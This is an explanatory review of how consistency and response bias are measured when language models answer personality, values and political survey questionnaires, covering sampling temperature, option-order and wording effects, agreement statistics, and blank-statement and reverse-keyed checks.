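# Asking language models to justify each questionnaire answer: effects on random and inconsistent responding

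## Questionnaires for language models and how consistency is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Researchers give these models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, on personality, values, political opinion and wellbeing, and treat the selected options as data. Models often select a different option even when the substance of the question is the same. Some researchers therefore ask the model to write a reason for every answer, expecting the answers to depend more on the questions and less on chance. The evidence on whether this works depends on how consistency is defined and measured.

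### Items, scales and keys

An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire and its answer options. Many items use a Likert scale, a set of ordered options that often runs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire that many of these studies use, has 44 such items. The score for a trait such as extraversion is the average of the answers to the items that measure it.

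Agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts against the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give an example from a neuroticism scale, where "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the answer to the reverse-keyed item from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. A worrier should agree with the first statement and disagree with the second. A respondent who agrees with both shows a response bias, which is a systematic preference for a position, label or direction of answer regardless of the item's content. This check is impossible with the 18-item work-performance scale that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave to 37 models, because the scale has no reverse-keyed items.

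### Describing a model and simulating people

Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho*, distinguish two uses of questionnaires with language models. Some researchers want to describe the model itself, for instance whether it scores as agreeable or cautious. Others use the model as a stand-in for human respondents. The prompt describes a person, the model answers as that person, and the researcher compares the simulated answers with a real survey or uses them instead of one. These simulations can be large. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), for example, uses two models to answer 15 questions for each of 14,000 personas from 28 countries.

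When the goal is to describe a model, variation between runs (complete administrations of an item or questionnaire) is mostly a nuisance. A model that scores as introverted in one run and extraverted in the next has no score worth reporting. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the standard psychometric limit, which is that the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.40 therefore caps every such correlation at about 0.63.

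Simulation needs some variation. Among 100 people of the same age, sex, education and party, 60 might support a policy and 40 oppose it. A model that always answers "support" matches 60 of them, which is the best possible individual-level agreement (how often a simulated answer matches that of the person it stands for), but it makes the group look unanimous. A model that answers "support" in 60% of runs matches only 52 people on average but reproduces the split, which is good distributional fit. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, doubt that perfect agreement is desirable in simulation, since a short description of a person leaves much about that person's answers open. However, the match with the survey is a coincidence if the model answers "oppose" in 40% of runs only because the prompt sometimes lists that option last.

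### How a model arrives at an option

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose that after a five-point item the model gives probability 0.60 to "4", 0.25 to "5" and 0.15 to "3". Sampling picks one of the three at random with those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become about 0.81, 0.14 and 0.05. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. With the same model, the chance that two runs agree is about 0.45 at T = 1, 0.68 at T = 0.5 and 1 at T = 0.

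Published consistency figures are hard to compare because studies used different temperatures. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, ran most of their experiments at temperature 0. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, used 0.2, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used 0.7, and Schelb and colleagues used 1.0. Lin warns that temperature 0 may be the setting least representative of how people ordinarily use a model. Many studies could not have detected variation between repeated answers. Of the 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists, seven seem to have drawn a single sample and three used greedy decoding.

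The researcher then has to extract an answer from the model. One way is to use the token probabilities directly instead of sampling a reply, usually those for the reply's first token. For a question on the 2016 US presidential vote, Ahnert and colleagues count the probability of the token "Don" towards Donald Trump. This method gives a distribution over all the options from one query, but it fails when the model would have opened with "My answer is", because the first token is then unrelated to the choice.

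The other way is to let the model write a reply and then extract the chosen option from it. Software can restrict the reply to valid options, or a second program can interpret free text. Schelb and colleagues found that a simple rule, which counts the words and numbers a reply shares with each option, did better than a classifier they had trained to handle replies such as "neither Option 1 nor 4". Any such step can add errors that look exactly like instability in the model.

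### Three reply formats

An invented example of a questionnaire item is "I plan a task before I start it", with options from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A prompt can ask for the answer in three ways.

| Format | What the prompt requests | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | The number only | 4 |
| Reason-first | A reason, then the number | A plan exposes gaps in a request early, though a short task hardly needs one. 4 |
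| Choice-first | The number, then a reason | 4. A plan exposes gaps in a request early, though a short task hardly needs one. |

The reason-first and choice-first replies contain the same words, but a model writes from left to right, so the justification can affect the number only in the reason-first reply. Ahnert and colleagues enforce the order with a template that has one field for the option in the direct-choice version and adds a free-text field before it in the reason-first version. The distinction is less clear for reasoning models, which are trained to write a reasoning trace before they answer, so even a bare "4" may follow several paragraphs of text.

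Requiring a reason is intended to make a model consider an item's content when it selects an option. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tried adding the instruction "please provide your reasoning before the final answer" to their prompts, hoping for more accurate answers, more uniform replies and fewer missing ones. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) instead asked models to explain their choices afterwards as a sanity check, and took sensible explanations as a sign that the models had understood the items.

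*Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) required crowd workers to justify their answers, and those who gave poor justifications generally scored at or below chance. The justifications helped the researchers identify inattentive workers and discard their answers, but this doesn't show that having to justify answers makes people more attentive.

### Kinds of consistency

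The simplest test repeats an identical prompt and compares the answers. Psychologists call the human equivalent test–retest reliability. The remaining tests change something that ought not to matter:

- **Option order.** The same options appear in another sequence, often reversed. A change of answer is an option-order effect.
- **Item order.** The same items appear in another sequence, and a change of answer is an item-order effect.
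- **Paraphrase.** The item keeps its meaning and changes its wording.
- **Answer scale.** The options get letters in place of numbers, or the scale gains or loses a middle category.

Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, distinguish three ways to present a questionnaire: each item in a fresh conversation, all items one after another in the same conversation, and all items in a single prompt. The first rules out item-order effects because the model sees no other items when it answers. Tosato and colleagues asked items one by one in a running conversation and shuffled them into 250 orders. They set the temperature to 0 so that sampling could not account for the differences they found.

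*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes sets of 6 to 20 wordings for each item from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. One paraphrase of "How important is family in your life?" was "How much does family matter in your life?" The answers sometimes changed when only the capitalization of "God" was different. Changes to the answer scale are harder to judge, because a 3 on a five-point scale has no exact counterpart on a four-point one.

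A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kreutner and colleagues report the share of answers that stayed fully robust under each change. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, it was 50% when the options were in reverse order and 66% under paraphrase. The much smaller Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern, with 68% under reversal and 53% under paraphrase. A claim that a prompt makes answers "more consistent" therefore means little unless we know which change the researchers made.

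### Measures of agreement

Suppose ten runs of one item give seven 4s, two 5s and one 2. The mean is 4.0. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean: the two 5s contribute 1 each and the 2 contributes 4, so the result is √(6/10), or about 0.77. (This is the population formula. Dividing by 9 instead of 10 gives 0.82.)

Repeat agreement is the probability that two runs give the same answer to an item. Ten runs make 45 pairs. The seven runs that answered 4 form 21 matching pairs and the two that answered 5 form one more, so the estimate is 22/45, or 0.49. Choosing evenly at random among five options would give 0.20.

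Unlike repeat agreement, standard deviation depends on how far apart the answers are. If the stray answer had been a 3 instead of a 2, the standard deviation would drop to 0.54, but repeat agreement would stay at 0.49. Standard deviation also requires options that can be treated as numbers, so it can't be used for a question about which party someone voted for.

Standard deviations for single items and for trait scores are also not directly comparable. If the noise in nine items is independent, averaging them reduces a standard deviation of 0.77 to about 0.26. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reports trait-level standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and compares them with 0.7 to 0.9 for a human crowd. This comparison makes the model look more consistent relative to humans than it is, because the human figure measures differences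 between people. Running the model again is equivalent to asking the same person again.

Another common measure is the share of runs that give the most frequent option, which is 70% in the example. Across 19 model configurations with ten runs per condition, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports medians between 63% and 84%, depending on the question, against a chance baseline of 20% for five-point scales. That baseline is too low because, in ten random draws from five options, the most frequent option accounts for about 38% of the draws on average. The medians are also above 38%, but by a smaller margin.

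Chance-corrected measures ask how much agreement remains after allowing for what luck would produce. Fleiss's kappa comes from studies in which several raters judge the same cases; here the runs are the raters and the items are the cases. Its formula is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is repeat agreement averaged over the items, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if every answer came at random from the pool of all answers to all items. To get Pₑ, one squares each option's share of the pool and adds up the squares. If P is 0.49 and the pool is spread evenly over five options, Pₑ is 0.20 and kappa is about 0.36. If instead every item drew the same seven 4s, two 5s and one 2, Pₑ would be 0.54 and kappa would fall to −0.11. The runs would then agree only because the model favours 4 everywhere.

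Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between runs of the same item and Dₑ is the average disagreement between answers from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to count disagreement. With squared differences, a 4 against a 5 costs 1 and a 4 against a 2 costs 4. The pairs in the worked example then differ by 1.33 on average, an evenly spread pool by about 4, and alpha comes to 0.67. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, yet the same answers can give a kappa of 0.36 and an alpha of 0.67, so it is unsafe to compare one paper's kappa with another's alpha.

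These figures can depend heavily on how answers are read from the model. Ahnert and colleagues computed kappa across four versions of each answer scale, which used either full text or index labels, in original or reversed order. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), kappa was 0.27 when they read first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model generated one of the valid options.

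### Why consistency is not validity

A model that always answers 3 has a standard deviation of zero and a repeat agreement of 1, and it will pass every test of item order and paraphrase. But its answers give no information about the trait being measured, because they would be the same if the items were about something else. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item of a 300-item personality inventory. The score such a model gets depends on how the items are keyed. A model that always answers 4 scores 4 on a scale whose items are all forward-keyed, and 3 on one where half of them are reverse-keyed.

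Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the researcher takes it to measure. Lin compares consistent but uninformative answers to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading each time and hardly any information about the water. Correcting for chance agreement detects the most extreme case, where every answer in the pool is, say, a 3. Expected agreement is then perfect, so kappa and alpha are both undefined (zero divided by zero).

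Alpha can be high across repeated runs even when a model's answers vary with the prompt and are wrong. Huang and Lee gave models six facts about each of 340 respondents to a US survey and had them predict how each person had answered a question on whether vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made nearly the same predictions in all ten runs, with alphas of 0.970 and 0.972. Claude predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% had, and its average answer on the five-point scale was 0.56 points too sceptical. Gemini's average was off by only 0.05 points, but it put 63% of its predictions in a single category and almost never chose the neutral option, which a quarter of the respondents had picked.

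## Why the same question can get different answers

A model's answers to the same question can vary for several reasons, which produce different patterns in the data. Some of the variation comes from random sampling. Some comes from prompt changes that don't alter the question's meaning, such as reordering the options, rewording the question or placing other items earlier in the conversation. Some prompts also force a model to choose when it would otherwise have declined.

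### Sampling from a spread-out distribution

Suppose an item has two options, and the model gives probability 0.55 to "agree" and 0.45 to "disagree". If the software samples at temperature 1, two runs will both produce "agree" with probability 0.55² = 0.3025 and both produce "disagree" with probability 0.45² = 0.2025. They therefore give the same answer with probability 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from two coin tosses. Sampling makes answers vary between runs of an identical prompt. Nothing in the prompt predicts which run will give which answer, but over many runs the shares settle near 55% and 45%.

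Some models show much more of this variation than others. In Huang and Lee's vaccine study, Claude and Gemini barely varied, but GPT-5.4-mini's alpha between repeated runs was only 0.60. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had models play people with given demographic characteristics and answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. At temperature 1, only 1.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 2.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed between two runs of the same prompt. If a model gave an item's two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, its answer would change in 49.5% of such pairs, so these two models must have put nearly all the probability on one option for most items.

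### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, a model choosing between "agree" and "disagree" answers "agree" every time, whether it gives that answer a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Repeat agreement is 1 in both cases, although the answer at 0.55 is much easier to change. A trivial edit, such as replacing "opinion" with "view", could lower the probability of "agree" from 0.55 to 0.49, and the model would then answer "disagree" every time.

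| | Original prompt | Edited prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "agree" | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Share of "agree" at temperature 1 | 55% | 49% |
| Repeat agreement at temperature 1 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Share of "agree" at temperature 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Repeat agreement at temperature 0 | 1 | 1 |

With sampling, the edit moves the share by six points, and a researcher would need roughly 1,000 runs of each prompt to detect this reliably. At temperature zero, the answer reverses in every run. The same edit would not reverse the answer to the 0.99 item. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's), "agree" leads by 0.2 on the close item and by 4.6 on the other, so reversing the second answer takes a shift about 23 times as large. Repeating a single prompt at temperature zero does not show which kind of item it is.

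Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, separate these sources of variation with the law of total variance. If C is the score and s is the version of the prompt, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

E[Var(C | s)] is the average variance within one version of the prompt, which they call response entropy. Var(E[C | s]) is the variance of the average score across versions, which they call prompt sensitivity. In the example, if "agree" scores 1, "disagree" scores 0, and we use the two prompts equally often, the formula gives 0.2487 + 0.0009 = 0.2496 at temperature 1 and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 at temperature 0. The total hardly changes, but at temperature 0 all of it is prompt sensitivity. A researcher who tries only one prompt at temperature 0 will therefore see no variation, while one who tries several will see stark disagreement between them.

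Debevc and colleagues avoid this problem by directly reading the probability a model assigns to each answer option. They gave eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answer options and no neutral one. It scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Across 300 combinations of prompt features, the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all markedly affected a model's scores.

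Even at temperature zero, a model that runs on a company's servers can give different outputs for the same prompt. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, cites measurements by Atıl and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by up to 15% between repeated runs.

### Positions and labels

A model that tends to choose a particular position in the list of options keeps choosing it when the researcher reorders them, so its answer changes. As an extreme case, Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and +4.36 on the social axis. This looks like a distinct authoritarian leaning, but averaging over reversed options and reversed labels brings both scores to zero.

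In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models for human-like biases using 62 items from the World Values Survey. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers told them to reply with only the label of an option. Each item had an original version and 11 altered ones. Some altered versions changed the options, for instance by reversing them, removing "don't know", or adding or removing a middle category. Others introduced typing errors, synonyms or a paraphrase, and one combined a paraphrase with reversed options. The researchers ran every version 25 times on each model, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

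All nine models favoured whichever option came last. The effect was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the same option more than 20 times as often when that option came last as when it came first. A ratio this large can result from a low starting point, since a rise from 1% of answers to 20% is also 20-fold. People tend to favour late options when they hear a survey read aloud and early ones when they read it themselves.

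Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often an altered item produced exactly the same distribution of answers as the original. The distributions often matched on more than half of the items for the two largest models, but on fewer than 5% on average for Llama 3.2 1B. Combining paraphrase and reversal reduced exact matches the most for every model except Phi-3.5-mini. Exact matches were rarer on ten-point scales than on four-point ones.

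An exact match is a strict standard for a model whose answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. If a model picks between two answers with fixed probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, two batches of 25 answers will have identical counts only about 11% of the time. The small models gave more varied answers to identical prompts, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the alterations is probably sampling noise. The preference for the last option is harder to explain this way, because noise would not push all nine models in the same direction.

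Those models date from 2024, but newer ones are also affected. When Chen and colleagues reversed the options on the General Social Survey questions, 9.8% of Sonnet 4.6's answers and 10.8% of Haiku 4.5's changed. Reversing the options changed about nine times as many of Sonnet's answers as rerunning the same prompt did, and about four times as many of Haiku's. Repeated runs of one prompt would have made both models look almost perfectly stable. In a smaller check with World Values Survey items, reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers and 22.6% of Haiku's.

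In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, models' average scores in the normal and reversed orders correlated at 0.93 with closed answer options, and the mean change was too small to distinguish from zero. This can be consistent with the result from Chen and colleagues, who counted changes in individual answers, because those changes can cancel out in an average. A position effect may therefore make single answers unreliable but do little harm to a comparison of models' overall scores.

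The most striking recent figure on option order may reflect how the answers were scored. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. They measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that gave an item's most common answer. On opinion and value questions, consistency was 0.77 when they replaced the option labels with numbers or symbols, but 0.33 when they shuffled the options. If four options rotate through every position, a model that always picks the same position scores 0.25, so 0.33 would mean that content had hardly any influence. But shuffling also lowered consistency to 0.49 on objective questions, where a model that knows the correct answer should choose it in any position. The method section explains how the researchers mapped replaced labels back to the original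 options, but for shuffled options it mentions only that they tracked the correct answer where there was one. If they compared the letters chosen rather than the content of the options, a model that followed the content would have counted as inconsistent.

### Wording and layout

If a model is sensitive to wording, its answers agree across repeats of one phrasing but differ between phrasings. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of this in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They collected 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires and asked 17 models, at temperature zero, whether they agreed with each one, yes or no.

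Changes in layout alone disrupted some models. Adding a single space after the final colon of the prompt cut Falcon-7B's share of valid answers from 100% to 0%. BLOOMZ-7B1 always gave a valid answer, but when two spaces replaced a line break after the colon, only 56% of its answers stayed the same, compared with the 50% expected from random answering.

Shu and colleagues then reversed the meaning of every statement, either by inserting a word such as "not" or by rephrasing the statement without a negative word. A consistent respondent should switch between yes and no. Of the 15 models that gave enough valid answers to test, ten did about as well as chance or worse, and all 15 did worse on the rephrased statements than on those with an inserted "not". Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60% on both kinds of negation, on reversed options and on a switch from yes/no to true/false. BLOOMZ-1B1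 stayed consistent when the labels changed but failed at negation, as one would expect from a model that gives nearly the same answer to everything. On average, telling the models to adopt a personality made them less consistent under negation.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made much smaller changes. They gave Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 the propositions of the Political Compass Test with ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and the same sentence with "view" in place of "opinion", again at temperature zero. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant,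 but each model's furthest positions were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

At temperature zero, these reversals could come from tiny shifts in probability on items where the top two answers are almost equally likely, as in the worked example, or from large shifts on other items. A count of reversals cannot distinguish the two. The contradictions were concentrated in a subset of propositions, which would fit a mixture of items with nearly tied answers and items where one answer is much more likely than the rest.

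The wording of the options also affects answers. *Measuring the Machine* reports that models consistently preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and tended to avoid "rather important". This differs from a position or label bias because the preference would stay with the words wherever they appeared in the list. Kamal and colleagues found that changes in wording had comparatively mild effects, with consistency on opinion and value questions at 0.89 under paraphrase and 0.93 when synonyms replaced single words.

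### Earlier items and changes to the service

When a model answers several items in one conversation, its input for each new item includes the earlier questions and its own answers. The order of the items can therefore affect its answers, and Tosato and colleagues tested for this by shuffling their questionnaires.

Vasilyev measured something similar under ordinary use. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, with all 40 in a single prompt. The configurations were Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and a Mistral chatbot. He ran the same prompt twice a day in fresh chats and put the actions in a new random order each day.

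Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days, which listed the actions in a different order, differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. The new order is the likelier cause of this increase, though the design can't fully separate it from the passing of a day. Extending the gap from one day to 25 added only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral, whose service changed partway through, so a single day should have made very little difference. How far an action had moved in the list mattered little, so the effect seems to come from the changed prompt as a whole rather than from a preference for early or late places.

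The system behind a chatbot's name can also change partway through a study. Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service on 27 September, with little visible change in the interface beyond a renamed option. The chatbot's confidence ratings fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and its scores became milder. On five days in mid-September, Opus 5 gave a score of zero to 8% of the actions at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with the usual 0.2% to 2.5%. Vasilyev could not find the cause. Such a change appears in the data as a shift that starts on a particular date and affects many items at once. A researcher who collects repeated runs over several weeks could mistake it for randomness in the model.

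### Being made to choose

Many questionnaires have no option for "it depends" or "I have no view". Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass Test with language models told the model to pick one of the four options. They removed that instruction and counted how often ten models still picked one. Mistral 7B did so for 71% or 76% of the propositions, depending on the version, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of 100 replies without a valid choice, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, 63 argued for both sides, and only six were refusals to answer.

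The researchers tried four instructions insisting that the models choose an answer, ranging from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B v0.1 followed all four, while the GPT-4 models followed almost none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing an answer when the prompt added the threats.

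Röttger and colleagues then asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. On 23 propositions for Mistral and 19 for GPT-3.5, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Random answering would have produced changes in both directions, so the answer format must have shifted the answers. The free-text answers also varied across the ten writing tasks, with Mistral giving conflicting answers on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13.

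In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the neutral answers "equal preference" and "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral.

They also ranked each model's values twice, once from these comparisons and once from its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2 when the abstract comparisons were also forced, and at about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally and the researchers excluded those answers. Forcing answers on pairs where the model had no preference had apparently added noise to the ranking. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices remained.

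Forcing a model to choose can increase the effect of the other causes. If the model has no clear preference, it may give the options similar probabilities, and sampling, position or a small change in wording can then decide the answer. One could test this by checking whether a model's forced answers change most on the items where it abstains when allowed to.

### Why some studies find consistent answers

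Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics in four languages. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B, were relatively consistent on all four comparisons. These models were at least as consistent as 165 human participants on paraphrases and related questions.

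Moore and colleagues cite model size as one reason their results differ from earlier work. The open models that Shu and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the three models that passed their tests. Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on only two models, one with 7 billion parameters. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that larger models answered more consistently, although even Llama 3.3 70B favoured the last option.

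How consistent a model appears also depends on how consistency is measured. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options instead of counting changed answers. They used a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. A fall in the probability of "agree" from 0.55 to 0.49 gives about 0.02. Röttger and colleagues, working at temperature zero, would have recorded the same change as a contradiction.

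This also favors the models in the comparison with people. A person gives one answer per question, which counts as a probability of 1. Someone who is almost evenly divided and switches from "agree" to "disagree" is therefore scored as completely inconsistent, while a model that is just as divided and makes the same switch gets an inconsistency score close to zero.

Finally, the studies used different questions. Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving and national parks, on which models were more consistent. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, and GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent. Consistency also varied widely among the controversial topics. Llama 3's average inconsistency was 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum.

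## Telling random answers from biased or meaningful ones

Consistency across prompts is not enough to tell random answers from biased or meaningful ones. A model with a position bias may change its answer when the options are reordered, but that change is predictable. A model that picks "agree" for every statement gives consistent answers that don't depend on the question, and it would also agree with a blank statement.

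A model that answers randomly ignores the item and chooses among the options by chance. A model with a response bias also ignores the item, but its choices follow a systematic pattern. An indifferent model considers the item but has no clear preference, so it gives the options similar probabilities. In context-dependent answering, the model's choice depends on both the item's content and the rest of the prompt. A few runs of one item can look the same in all four cases, so researchers need tests that distinguish them.

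### Comparing answers with an even spread

If a model answers at random, its probabilities should be close to even on every item. Normalised entropy measures how close they are:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and k is the number of options. H is 1 for an even spread and 0 when one option has all the probability. A 90–10 split between two options gives 0.47.

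Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this measure to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. Each prompt contained a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer", and they recorded the probability of each letter as the next token.

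When the options were in the census's order, entropy differed much more between models than between questions. Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, had about the same entropy on both questions. Larger base models had higher entropy, because the smaller ones put most of the probability on whichever option was labeled A.

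The researchers measured this "A-bias" as the average probability of "A" over all option orders, minus the 1/k expected without a bias, where k is the number of options. On a two-option question, a model that gives "A" a probability of 80%, whichever answer it labels, has an A-bias of 0.30. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and instruction-tuned models had about as much as base models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues balanced out the bias by asking each question with its options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaging the probabilities for each answer. For the base models, the averaged probabilities were nearly even across the options, with an entropy of about 1 regardless of the question or model size.

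Averaging can produce an even spread in more than one way, so this does not mean that all the base models answered at random. The table shows three hypothetical models answering a yes/no question.

| Invented model | "Yes" listed first | "Yes" listed last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the first option 90% | 90% yes | 10% yes | 50% yes |
| Has no preference | 50% yes | 50% yes | 50% yes |
| Gives "yes" 90% | 90% yes | 90% yes | 90% yes |

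The model that favours the first option and the model with no preference have the same average across option orders, so they can be told apart only by looking at each order separately. Base models with up to a few billion parameters were mostly biased, while larger ones were closer to even within each order. Because the prompts described no particular person, an even split is a reasonable response to a question about the person's sex, but not to one about whether they have just given birth.

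After the same balancing, the entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so the content of the questions had some influence. But their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the census, but its answers were closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These results undermine a common method of judging whose opinions a model represents by finding the group whose survey answers are most similar to the model's. If the model's answers are spread nearly evenly across the options, the best match will be whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were most aligned with people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Catholic. In the same surveys, these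 groups' answers were the most evenly spread in their categories.

### Blank statements and identical answers

Balancing the option order removes a preference for a position, but not a preference for an option's wording. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, found an extreme case of such a preference. They gave base models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters about 1,000 personality statements, such as "You love to daydream", with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". They proposed that a valid answer must have "option-order symmetry", meaning that it stays the same when the options are reordered.

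With lettered options, none of the five models in the main results gave stable answers when the options were reversed. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. All five models then gave stable answers, but four of them chose "very accurate" for every statement, and GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very inaccurate" for 99.8% of them.

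Song and colleagues replaced the statements with an empty string to test whether they affected the models' answers. The models preferred the same option for the blank statement as they had chosen for nearly all the real ones. Their order-stable answers therefore came almost entirely from a fixed preference for one option.

A model that always chose "very accurate" scored 3.38 for openness, close to the human average of 3.44, because the trait score combined forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The standard deviation across items made this uniform answering easier to detect. It was 1.97, compared with 1.13 for people, because every item scored either 5 or 1.

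Song and colleagues tried to correct the preference by dividing each option's probability by its probability under the blank statement. The models then chose a wider range of options, but the correction exposed another response bias, as their answers again depended on the order. These were small or old base models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but a blank-statement test is easy to run and works on any model.

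### Comparing items with their opposites

A questionnaire with reverse-keyed items allows a similar check without blank statements. Meyer and colleagues turned it into a calculation, which starts from a simple model of an answer x:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so a respondent's mean raw answer is θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. A higher b raises both means, while a higher θ raises the forward-keyed mean and lowers the reverse-keyed one.

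Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a five-point scale and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The average of the two means is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint of 3, so the response bias b is 0.8. Half their difference is 0.4, which puts the trait level θ 0.4 above the midpoint, at 3.4. The forward-keyed items alone would make the model look high on the trait, but 0.8 of the 1.2 points above the midpoint come from a tendency to choose high numbers.

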